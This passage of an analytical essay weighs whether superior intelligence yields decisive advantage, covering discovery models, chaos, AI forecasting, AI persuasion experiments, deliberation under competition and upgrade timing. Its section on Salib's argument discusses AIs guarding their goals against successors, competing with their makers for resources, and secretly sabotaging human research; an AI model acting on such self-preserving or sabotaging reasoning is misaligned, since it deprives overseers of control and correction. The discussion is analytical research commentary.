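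A program can also search for longer during the game instead of training for longer beforehand. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. For any one network, more search helped a lot, either immediately or after a slow start, but the benefit eventually levelled off.

Elo ratings also assume a single scale of strength. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Jones points out that ratings are useless for rock-paper-scissors, where this is false. It may also be false in war or business, if each strategy is strong against some rivals and weak against others.

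### Luuk's model of discovery

A Hex program knows the rules and can try out any move without consequences, but competitors in other settings often have to find out what works. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models this as a search through hypotheses. It treats intelligence as the probability β that an agent goes straight to the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise the agent picks a hypothesis at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that are productive, the agent's chance of choosing a productive one is β + (1 − β)r.

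Every test takes the same time, so the speed-up of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances:

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

If two agents have β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1, and half of all hypotheses are productive, the first agent is only 1.7 times as fast as the second, because the second does well by guessing. If one in a hundred hypotheses is productive, the first is 8.3 times as fast. As the share of productive hypotheses, r, approaches zero, the speed ratio M approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

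Luuk then simulated agents exploring 100 linked hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. The more intelligent agent (β = 0.9) finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the less intelligent one (β = 0.1). Its advantage was smallest when the agents already knew most of what they needed and Luuk had added no dead ends, and largest when nine-tenths of the hypotheses were certain dead ends and each test was a slow physical experiment. In the slow physical scenario, the more intelligent agent still needed 979 units of time, and even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902. In a digital scenario where tests were a hundred times as fast, the more intelligent agent needed 10.5.

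Luuk concludes that intelligence helps most where there are many dead ends, but that slow experiments still keep progress in those areas slow in absolute terms. He accepts that purely digital contests are an exception.

The ceiling of nine is less informative than it looks because it follows from the two values of β, which Luuk chose rather than measured. When he gave the weaker agent a β of 0.0009, the ceiling rose to 1,000 and the simulated speed-ups reached 82. A real agent's β probably varies with the difficulty of the task, although Luuk says the ceiling does not. For example, a club player finds the best move in most simple positions but in few complicated ones. If the weaker agent's β falls faster than the stronger agent's as problems get harder, the ceiling rises.

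A ninefold speed-up can also be enough to win. Luuk's model doesn't include competition, but it is easy to add. Suppose two agents race to make one discovery. The more intelligent agent has a β of 0.9, the other has a β of 0.1, and productive hypotheses are so rare that the agents are unlikely to find one by chance. The more intelligent agent makes the discovery first 89% of the time, they tie 10% of the time, and the other wins about 1% of the time.

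### Shortening the experiments

Luuk's most questionable assumption is that intelligence never shortens or replaces an experiment. He calls it the model's "strongest structural commitment" and says that a new experimental method would itself need testing. That is true, but the agent has to test the method only once and benefits in every later experiment. Suppose a project needs 50 tests in a row, each lasting ten days. If the agent spends the first 100 days developing a reliable simulation that cuts each test to one day, it finishes after 150 days instead of 500. This speedup multiplies the gain from choosing better hypotheses, so the ceiling no longer holds.

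Luuk also assumes that each test settles a single hypothesis. He argues that more informative tests would reduce the number of experiments only by a constant factor, which the ceiling already covers. But suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals works, and an agent can mix many of them in one test. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average, but the agent needs only ten if each test mixes half of the remaining candidates. With twice as many chemicals, testing one at a time takes twice as long, while the halving method needs one more test. The agent gets this advantage from designing better tests, even if it has no idea which chemical works.

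Other tests are much harder to speed up. Luuk's example is a new drug, which may need years of clinical trials and decades of observation. Running many experiments at once does not help when each depends on the result of the last, so even the most intelligent competitor has to wait for every experiment that nobody can shorten or skip.

### Limits on prediction

Some things remain unpredictable no matter how many experiments are run. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an initial error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. A player who measures the ball's position five times as precisely can predict only one more bounce, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely adds only about four.

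Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use such cases to argue that intelligence has ceilings. Their main example is the weather. They say that after about ten days, simulations predict it less accurately than the historical averages for the place. The limit is in dispute. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) puts it much later, but *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) raises the question of whether accurate AI weather models miss the "butterfly effect", the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. If the models do miss it, their long forecasts are weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

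AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Greater intelligence gives a player no advantage in tic-tac-toe, because people already play it perfectly, but a large advantage in chess. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces. A machine could still beat people, but only by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

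A comment in the online discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do, but denies that those limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity. An agent can also correct its course as events unfold. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to stories in which an AI sets off a long, exact chain of events with one remark, but a weak one if the AI can check the results every hour and adjust.

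### Engineers and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman applied a similar idea to strategy. They expected AI to outdo people at tasks whose results someone can judge on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software. But they expected extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns in strategies that take years and involve many people, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans. They doubted that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

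Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, companies would pick their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests. Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much.

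AI Impacts replies that companies may be trading some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. This would explain the scores even if more intelligence always helped. It adds that people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. It also thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't keep up with a superintelligent AI.

The same Swedish table contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. Executives' scores rose with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at firms with 25 to 249 and 0.85 at larger ones. Larger firms presumably face more complicated long-term decisions. We can't infer much from these figures about an AI far outside the human range.

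### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a fairer test of long-range judgement than chess, and AI has improved at it quickly. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

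The cup is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It attributes AI's advantage mainly to the speed and quantity of its research. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, such a system can do research that would take the author a week.

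This partly supports Barak and Edelman. AI systems gained on people by gathering more facts, and so far they have roughly matched the best human forecasters on the institute's questions. That could mean that it's hardly possible to forecast better than those people do, or that AI happened to reach their level in 2026 and will keep improving. We can't tell which while AI's results are still close to theirs.

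Better judgement helps with forecasting events months ahead. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But 300 days is still much shorter than a ten-year strategy.

A strategist has to forecast not only whether a rival will launch a product, but also what the rival will do if the strategist cuts its own prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. In autumn 2026, experts there still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

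Prediction markets show how much repetition can matter. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which takes almost 16 doublings. This was the sixth-best return in the history of the market Kalshi, so a typical forecaster can't expect similar results, and luck may have played a large part. The AI company FutureSearch had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

### Persuasion

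Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence would help an AI manipulate people, noting how little it helps someone trying to talk a child out of a toy. AI Impacts also suspected that the ceiling on persuasion was fairly low, partly because it may be impossible to predict exactly how a brain will respond.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did,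 and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

In another experiment, people could give part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The sceptics underestimated how persuasive AI would be, but they may have been right that superior reasoning has limited value in persuasion. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The effect on attitudes grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims added about four points, and adding another four would require tripling them again. Earlier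 experiments led by Hackenburg also found that the facts in a message mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring to the listener, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

The advantage also shrank with time. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. An AI that talks to every voter the day before a close election may therefore decide it, but the same conversations a year earlier might hardly matter. The participants were also paid to chat with a stranger for about 15 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign.

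### Which contests reward better decisions

Better decisions bring large returns when a competitor can play many rounds, test ideas cheaply and choose among many options that nobody has tried. They bring small returns when chance decides the result, when rivals are already near a ceiling, or when feedback is slow. Few contests fall neatly on one side:

| Contest | Favours the better decision-maker | Limits the advantage |
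|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Quick, cheap tests and many places to look | Rivals can find and repair the same flaws |
| Developing a drug | A vast number of untried molecules | Clinical trials take years |
| Winning an election | Millions of separate conversations | Effects fade, and the other side can use AI too |
| Fighting a war | Many small engagements | Chance, and defeats that nobody can reverse |

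These features can also offset one another. Suppose a coin toss decides nine rounds in ten and the better player wins the rest. The better player then wins a single round only 55% of the time, but wins a best-of-101 match 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time. Luck gives the weaker side a good chance of winning only when there are few rounds or when a few rounds matter far more than the rest.

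A leader with better AI would also try to choose its contests. It might avoid a war and sell software instead, then use the money to buy what it could not have won by force. Rivals can try to change the contest. Luuk simulated this by adding ten approval steps to a digital search, each taking twenty times as long as an ordinary test. The less intelligent agent's time rose from 90 units to 146, and the more intelligent agent's rose from 10.5 to 51.5, so the more intelligent agent went from being 8.6 times as fast to 2.8 times as fast. A defender with worse AI can slow a leader down in the same way if the leader cannot get around the approvals.

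## How much time competitors leave for thinking and improving

Approval steps put every competitor on the same timetable. More often, competitors decide for themselves how long to think, and someone else may act while they are still thinking. An AI laboratory faces this problem both when it chooses how long to spend on each decision and when it chooses how long to spend building better AI before using what it has.

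### When to stop collecting evidence

People and machines that decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out an efficient way to manage this trade-off when inspecting military supplies. In Wald's sequential test, the inspector checks items one at a time. After each item, he calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be from a good batch than from a bad one. He accepts the batch once this ratio reaches an upper limit and rejects it once the ratio falls to a lower limit. He sets both limits according to how often he is willing to be wrong.

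Suppose an urn contains either 60% red balls and 40% blue ones, or the reverse. Wald's test then amounts to drawing balls, putting each one back, until one colour is ahead by a set number, and then betting that the urn holds more of that colour.

| Lead required | Draws on average | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% |
| 6 | 25 | 92% |
| 10 | 48 | 98% |

A test that fixes the number of draws in advance would need about 47 to be right 92% of the time, almost twice as many as Wald's test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer draws on average.

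The required lead is an aspiration level for evidence, meaning the amount that is good enough to act on. Raising it helps less and less, since the first 25 draws improve the chance of being right by 42 percentage points and the next 23 by only six. The best level depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how much time or effort each draw takes. In a contest, it also depends on the rival, because every draw gives the rival time to act.

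### Two players, two urns

In *Rivals in the dark*, Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues (2014) studied this with a game for two players and two urns. The balls in each urn carry either a winning or a losing number, and neither player knows the numbers or how common they are. In every round, both players draw a ball from an urn of their choice and put it back. When one player stops drawing, that player chooses an urn and the other gets the remaining one. Each earns the average value of the balls in their urn.

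In *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, a dissertation that includes the study, Phillips (2014) reports simulations of the game with 10,000 random pairs of urns. Against a rival who will draw eight balls, the best plan is to draw seven, which secures the better urn 83% of the time. Stopping two draws too early, after five, lowers that only to 80%, but stopping two draws too late, after nine, lowers it to 16%.

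Because waiting too long is so much worse than stopping too soon, players who are unsure about their rivals should stop much earlier than they expect those rivals to:

| Rivals' planned draws | Best number of draws | Chance of the better urn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on average | 18 | 88% |
| Anything from 1 to 50, equally likely | 6 | 76% |
| 3.3 on average | 1 | 59% |

Then 180 students played for money, 36 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The median student playing alone drew 18 balls, while the median game between two students ended after one round. Part of this difference arises because the faster player ends the game for both, but if students had behaved in pairs exactly as they did alone, the median game would still have lasted 11 rounds. Students playing alone got the better urn 71% of the time. In pairs, those who chose first got it 58% of the time and the others 42%.

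Choosing first was therefore an advantage even with very little information. But these urns suited hasty players, because in about 79% of the simulated pairs a single draw was more likely to lead to the better urn than to the worse one. Haste would be more dangerous if an urn had frequent small gains and a rare, large loss.

*To act fast or to bide time?* (Markant, Phillips and colleagues) tested a game of that kind. Each option gave a result between −20 and 20 points 80% of the time, and a rare result between −200 and 200 points the other 20%. The players knew this, so they knew a few more draws could reveal something important. Competing pairs still stopped after 2.1 draws on average, while pairs who could see each other's choices but did not compete for the options averaged 5.1. In 63% of the competitive games, at least one player chose to stop without seeing any rare result.

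The players seem to have learned to hurry from losing. In the first game, the first player to stop did so about as early in competing pairs as in pairs that weren't competing. After that, the competing pairs drew less and less. The odds that the number of draws fell in the second game were more than three times as high if the player who stopped first in that game had lost the first one. Players drew more when there were four options instead of two, since losing the first choice then mattered less.

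People may hurry more than they should. In *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decisionmaking during competition*, Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues compared how people played a different game with computed optimal play. Relative to optimal play, people gathered less information before deciding when they competed than when they cooperated.

These experiments support the claim that rivals force one another to act on little evidence. But in all the urn games, both players draw at the same speed. Suppose one player could draw ten balls in the time her rival takes to draw one. She could draw eight before her rival finished drawing one, and by Phillips's figures she would get the better urn 84% of the time. If both were equally fast and stopped after one draw, each would get it half the time.

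If the rules allowed it, the slower player could restore even odds by picking an urn blindly at the start, since a blind choice between two urns is right half the time. But if only one of a hundred possible product designs works, a blind choice is right 1% of the time and poses little threat to the faster player.

Thinking faster also doesn't help if new evidence arrives at the same rate for everyone. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* describes an experiment in which some players could not obtain information faster than a set rate, so they could get ahead of a competitor only by guessing with less evidence. In Luuk's example, companies waiting for drug trials are in the same position.

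### Evolution under mild and extreme competition

In *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig let decision strategies evolve in a computer simulation. Each of 1,024 virtual agents has an urn of known value and can draw up to 100 times from an unknown urn before deciding whether to switch. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to have offspring, which inherit their strategies with small random changes. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each of three kinds of competition, each run lasting 500,000 rounds of selection.

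- **Indirect competition.** Each agent chooses alone, and competes with the others only through the number of its offspring.
- **Direct competition.** Two agents draw from the same unknown urn. The first to decide ends the game, and the other has to keep its own urn.
- **Extreme competition.** Two agents draw from each other's urns. The first to decide can take the other's urn and leave its own behind.

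Under indirect competition, the agents evolved to draw repeatedly, and more often when the balls in an urn varied more. They earned 3.12 on average, compared with 3.33 for perfect choices and 2.5 for random ones. Under direct competition, they drew less and adjusted less to the variation, but still earned 3.01 out of a possible 3.125. Under extreme competition, they always decided after one draw and earned 2.49.

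Hintze and colleagues conclude that modest competition favours the evolution of careful decisions and that too much competition prevents it. Under extreme competition, the agents no longer adjusted to the variation at all, and they did about as badly as randomly generated strategies when playing against them. Their low payoff is weaker evidence for the conclusion, because two agents were dividing two urns between them, so their average payoff had to be about 2.5 however well they chose.

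If real evolution worked this way, crude rules could be common because rivals left no time for better ones, even where a better decision would have been very valuable. The simulated agents could not evolve to draw faster than their opponents, though this is the change that people who expect an overwhelming advantage have in mind.

### What faster thinking is worth

The following model is only an illustration, but it helps to separate the speed of thought from the pressure of time. A company is deciding how to enter a new market. After t days of analysis, its decision is this good, on a scale from 0 to 1:

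1 − e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ (tau) measures how slowly the company thinks. If τ is ten days, the quality of its decision is 0.63 after ten days, 0.9 after 23 and 0.99 after 46. But a rival may act first and leave the company with nothing. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per day that this happens, so the chance that no rival has acted by day t is e^(−ht).

The company does best if it makes the product of quality and this chance as large as possible. Each further day improves the decision by less than the day before, while the risk of losing everything stays the same. The best time to stop is when the two balance:

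t = τ ln(1 + 1/(hτ))

The quality of the decision is then 1/(1 + hτ). With τ at ten days, the results are:

| Rival acts after, on average | hτ | Best time to decide | Quality | Chance of acting first | Quality × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 1 day | 0.09 | 39% | 0.035 |
| 10 days | 1 | 7 days | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 days | 0.1 | 24 days | 0.91 | 79% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 days | 0.01 | 46 days | 0.99 | 95% | 0.95 |

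If the company starts to think ten times as fast, hτ falls to a tenth of its value and the company's result improves by one row in the table. The result rises sevenfold, from 0.035 to 0.25, against a rival who acts after a day on average, but only by about a third, from 0.72 to 0.95, against one who acts after 100 days.

This supports one of the main replies to the argument from limited time. Competitors always have limited time, but how much they can think before a rival acts is what matters. If a rival will act in a day, a program that finishes its analysis in a minute has ample time, while a committee that meets weekly has very little. If AI makes the company think ten times as fast and its rivals act ten times as fast, hτ stays the same and the company gains nothing.

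The model also supports the sceptics on one point. A competitor with ample time gains little by thinking faster, because the result has a maximum here, as it does in Ana's car sale but not in her search for inventions.

Bottlenecks also reduce the gain. If τ is ten days, with five spent thinking and five waiting for test results, instant thinking would reduce it only to five days. Against a rival who acts after ten days on average, that would raise the result from 0.25 to 0.38, whereas cutting τ tenfold, to one day, would raise it to 0.72.

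The rival in this model ignores the company. A real rival might notice that the company had become faster and act sooner, while it still could.

### How long to keep improving

A competitor can also use its time to become faster at the work itself. Suppose a task takes 100 days, and each upgrade doubles working speed. The competitor cannot work on the task during an upgrade. If each upgrade takes 20 days, two are best, but if each upgrade also halves the time needed for the next, another one always helps:

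| Upgrades | Total days if each takes 20 | Total days if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 65 | 55 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 86 | 44 |

If upgrades keep getting faster, each additional one brings the total time closer to 40 days without ever reaching it. But if no upgrade can take less than ten days, three upgrades are best, and the total is 52.5 days.

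Doubling speed halves the remaining work time, so an upgrade that does this is worthwhile only if it takes less time than it saves. Longer projects therefore justify more upgrades. If each upgrade takes 20 days, the fastest way to finish a 1,000-day task is to make five upgrades first, which reduces the total to 131 days. A ten-day task doesn't justify even one. Gaining an advantage over all rivals combined is presumably a very long project, so someone attempting it could have good reason to spend a long time on self-improvement first.

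Competition isn't always a reason to stop improving early, though critics of an overwhelming advantage tend to assume it is. If only finished work counts, the plan with the shortest total time is best whatever the rivals do. For example, if the fastest plan includes two upgrades and finishes on day 65, a competitor who follows it beats every rival who finishes later, and making fewer upgrades wouldn't have helped against rivals who finish earlier.

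The critics are right if a contest can end suddenly and unfinished work counts. On day 30, a competitor who never upgraded has done 30% of the task, one who made a single 20-day upgrade has done 20%, and one who is still making a second upgrade has done none of it. The competitor with no upgrades leads until day 40, the one with a single upgrade leads from then until day 60, and the one with two upgrades leads after that.

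A laboratory can sell or use its present AI while it trains the next one. But both activities use the same limited chips and staff. A laboratory that expects a decisive contest within weeks would probably do better to move some chips and staff from training to immediate use.

### Moving first

Acting before a rival can itself be valuable, and economists have studied how this affects timing. In the "grab-the-dollar" game, which Phillips and colleagues compare with their own, a pot of money grows over time, and either of two players can take it at any moment, leaving the other with nothing. Each player wants to let the pot grow but still take it before the other does.

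In 1985, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed a similar problem, in which firms choose when to adopt a new technology that becomes cheaper over time. If there are only two firms and being first is valuable enough, fear that the other will adopt first makes one firm adopt so early that it ends up no better off than the firm that follows. If there is little to gain from being first, both may wait. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the first result does not hold in general for more than two firms.

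For example, suppose being first is worth 100 million euros before costs, and the firm that comes second makes 20 million after costs. Adoption costs 120 million at first and becomes five million cheaper every month, until it reaches 40 million in month 16. A firm with no rivals would wait until then and make 60 million. If there are two firms, one adopts in month 8, when the cost is 80 million and the leader makes 20 million, the same as the follower. If it waited any longer, the other firm would have a reason to adopt first.

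Now suppose that AI halves the cost of adoption for one of the firms. That firm can wait until just before month 8, because its rival has no reason to go first until then. It pays 40 million and makes 60 million. The race to be first can therefore destroy the benefits of leading when competitors are equal, but a competitor well ahead can keep much of them. How long it keeps them depends on whether others can imitate it.

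Rivals who form an alliance do not necessarily respond faster. *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, by Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, analyses contests in which the first person to take a costly action wins the prize for their whole group. More competition between groups shortens the delay before someone acts, but members of large groups are more reluctant to act. If five laboratories formed an alliance against a leader, each might wait for another to pay for the response.

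### Thinking in advance

The other main reply to the argument from limited time is that a competitor can do much of its thinking before the contest begins. Ana can compare neighbourhoods, check bus routes and decide on her maximum rent a week before she views any flats. She can then sign within minutes of finding a suitable one. Chess programs can play perfectly when seven or fewer pieces remain, because they look up the answer in tables that computers calculated years earlier. Training an AI system has a similar effect. Jones's Hex programs, for example, needed much less computation during a game if they had trained for longer.

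In the model of the company and its rival, ten days of analysis before the contest would give the company a decision of quality 0.63. Against a rival who acts after a day on average, the company should use that decision immediately, for a result of 0.63. If it started from nothing, its result would be 0.035, or 0.25 if it could think ten times as fast. Preparation can therefore be worth much more than speed when time is very short.

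But the company has to prepare for the right situation. If its analysis fits only one in ten of the contests it faces, its average result is about 0.095. This is almost three times as good as with no preparation, but much worse than 0.63. The number of possible situations also grows very quickly. If ten rivals can each respond in five ways, there are almost ten million combinations (5¹⁰), and no planner can study each one.

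An AI system can partly avoid this problem by learning skills that work in many situations, as chess players do, instead of storing a separate answer for each. A rival can still do something the training did not cover, or prepare its own responses in advance. For example, a bank could program its systems to cut off suspicious traffic automatically, so that an attacker gains less from thinking faster than the bank's staff.

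A competitor that acts immediately on a simple rule may have spent years choosing that rule. The success of simple rules under time pressure is therefore weak evidence that long deliberation is useless.

### Whether an AI would want a better successor

The reasons to stop improving discussed so far are that it takes too long or brings too little. The law professor Peter Salib gives a different reason in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts that AI may become able to improve itself, but argues that most AIs with this ability would have good reason not to use it.

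Salib's argument starts from the familiar case for fearing advanced AI. A very capable system can have almost any goal, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down. Alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its maker wants, is difficult. Salib points out that all this also applies when the maker is an AI. A more capable successor with different goals may take its maker's resources or destroy it.

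Salib argues that an AI may not be able to simply copy its own goals into its successor, because the goals an AI acquires in training can differ from those its designers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

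Salib imagines an AI that has learned to value bending metal because its designers rewarded it for making paper clips. It trains a better successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the designers' standard, but it is also a powerful competitor for the first AI's metal. The first AI could not easily prevent this by copying its real goals into the successor, because those goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

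Even an exact copy of an AI could be its competitor, if each wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*. Faster hardware would be safer for the AI, but Salib notes that getting it might require building a chip factory, which would take many steps that people could notice.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, or solving alignment. An AI that can improve itself but doesn't recognise the danger would go ahead, and one that has solved alignment could improve itself safely. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and solving alignment hardest, because ordinary people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about the human level, "at least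 if AIs have their way".

That condition is the main weakness of Salib's argument. As of late 2026, companies decide whether to train a better model, and METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI models were speeding up that work. Salib's definition of self-improvement excludes narrow AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals, but a company can still use such tools to improve its models repeatedly and gain an advantage. It is also unclear whether an AI that can explain the danger would act on it. Salib's evidence that AI can recognise the danger includes GPT-4's ability to explain the argument, but a system can do that without having a lasting goal of its own to protect.

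Competition can give an AI reason to build a successor even when it doubts that the successor would share its goals. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the successor would share them. If it expects a 90% chance of pursuing its goals undisturbed without a successor, it should not build one. But if it thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival's better system will otherwise displace it, it has only a 10% chance without a successor, and building one becomes the better gamble. An AI could also go ahead because it is careless or mistaken about the risk. Even if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to improve themselves, the remaining one can start the process.

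Salib acknowledges that an arms race could lead AIs to improve themselves even if each would rather not. He replies that they may cooperate better than people do, because there may be only a few at first and they might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. He suggests that they could also secretly sabotage human research to stop people building anything better. But he says that reading one another's code may be hard, for the same reason alignment is, and that cooperation could break down as people build more AIs.

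Even if Salib is right about most AIs, their caution may not slow the leader. Suppose a careful AI doing the 100-day task needs 20 days for each upgrade and another ten to check the new version's goals. It finishes soonest, on day 80, by upgrading only once. A rival that skips the checks finishes on day 65.

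## When simple rules predict better than complex models

In *Homo Heuristicus*, the cognitive scientists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that beyond some point, more information and more calculation can make predictions less accurate, even if they take no time or effort. This differs from the arguments so far, in which extra thinking could harm a decision only by taking time. If they are right, an AI that thinks a million times as fast as its rivals could still do worse than a rule of thumb on some decisions, and making it faster would not help.

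### Which of two cities is larger

Their main example is take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested it on judging which of two German cities had more people. It relies on cues, which are facts that hint at the answer, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when it favours one of the two. The football cue has a validity of 87%.

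A person who uses take-the-best proceeds as follows:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she picks that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she compares them on the cue with the highest validity.
3. If that cue favours one city, she picks it and ignores everything else she knows.
4. If it doesn't, she tries the next most valid cue, and guesses if she runs out of cues.

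Here is what she finds for Hamburg and Cologne:

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league football team | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No |
| One-letter number plate | 75% | No | Yes |

She stops at the fifth cue, whether a city is a state capital, and correctly picks Hamburg, which had about 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 950,000. She never reaches the number-plate cue, which favours Cologne. Her answer would be the same even if all the remaining cues favoured Cologne. The state-capital cue also leads her to wrongly pick Düsseldorf over Essen, which had about 51,000 more people.

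Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different amounts about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and tested them on all 3,403 pairs. They compared take-the-best with five methods that use every cue. The most sophisticated was multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data and allows for overlap between cues. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, using on average only about six of the 20 available pieces of information. Regression was right 65.7% of the time, and tallying, which just counts the cues in each city's favour, 65.6%.

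The result was a tie, with regression slightly ahead (69.4% to 69.1%) when the simulated people knew every cue for the cities they recognised. The first step also mattered a lot. Two of the other methods sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of, and scored only about 62%. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made both follow the first step too, the gap disappeared.

A more important limitation was that the regression weights and the validities both came from the same cities that the simulated people then judged, so the test did not involve any predictions about new cities.

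### Hindsight and foresight

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this with 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, the fertility of fish and the dropout rates of Chicago high schools. They fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
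|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| First useful cue, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known data best, but take-the-best and tallying both predicted new cases better. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that the experienced decision theorists they asked usually guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

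These 20 problems may not be typical. A commenter on the online essay *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* suspected that the original test, which used cities, suited the winner. Ten of the later data sets came from a textbook on regression, so the researchers are unlikely to have picked those to make regression look bad. But they turned every measurement into a yes or no, depending on whether it was above or below the median. This treats a house slightly larger than the median the same as an enormous one, so regression loses information it could have used.

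Regression is also a fairly weak method to compare against. In 2003, Chater and colleagues used the city problem to compare take-the-best with a neural network and other machine-learning methods. Take-the-best did at least as well as the others when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but worse when they had learned from more. In 2006, Brighton showed that the test cases included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size. He found the same pattern in most of the 20 data sets.

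These machine-learning methods are far simpler than the AI systems of 2026, which have learned from vast amounts of other material before they are given a new problem. Some recent work on heuristics also examines how people think rather than which method predicts best. For example, *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) reports that simple counts describe how people judge cause and effect at least as well as standard Bayesian models do.

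### Bias, variance and noise

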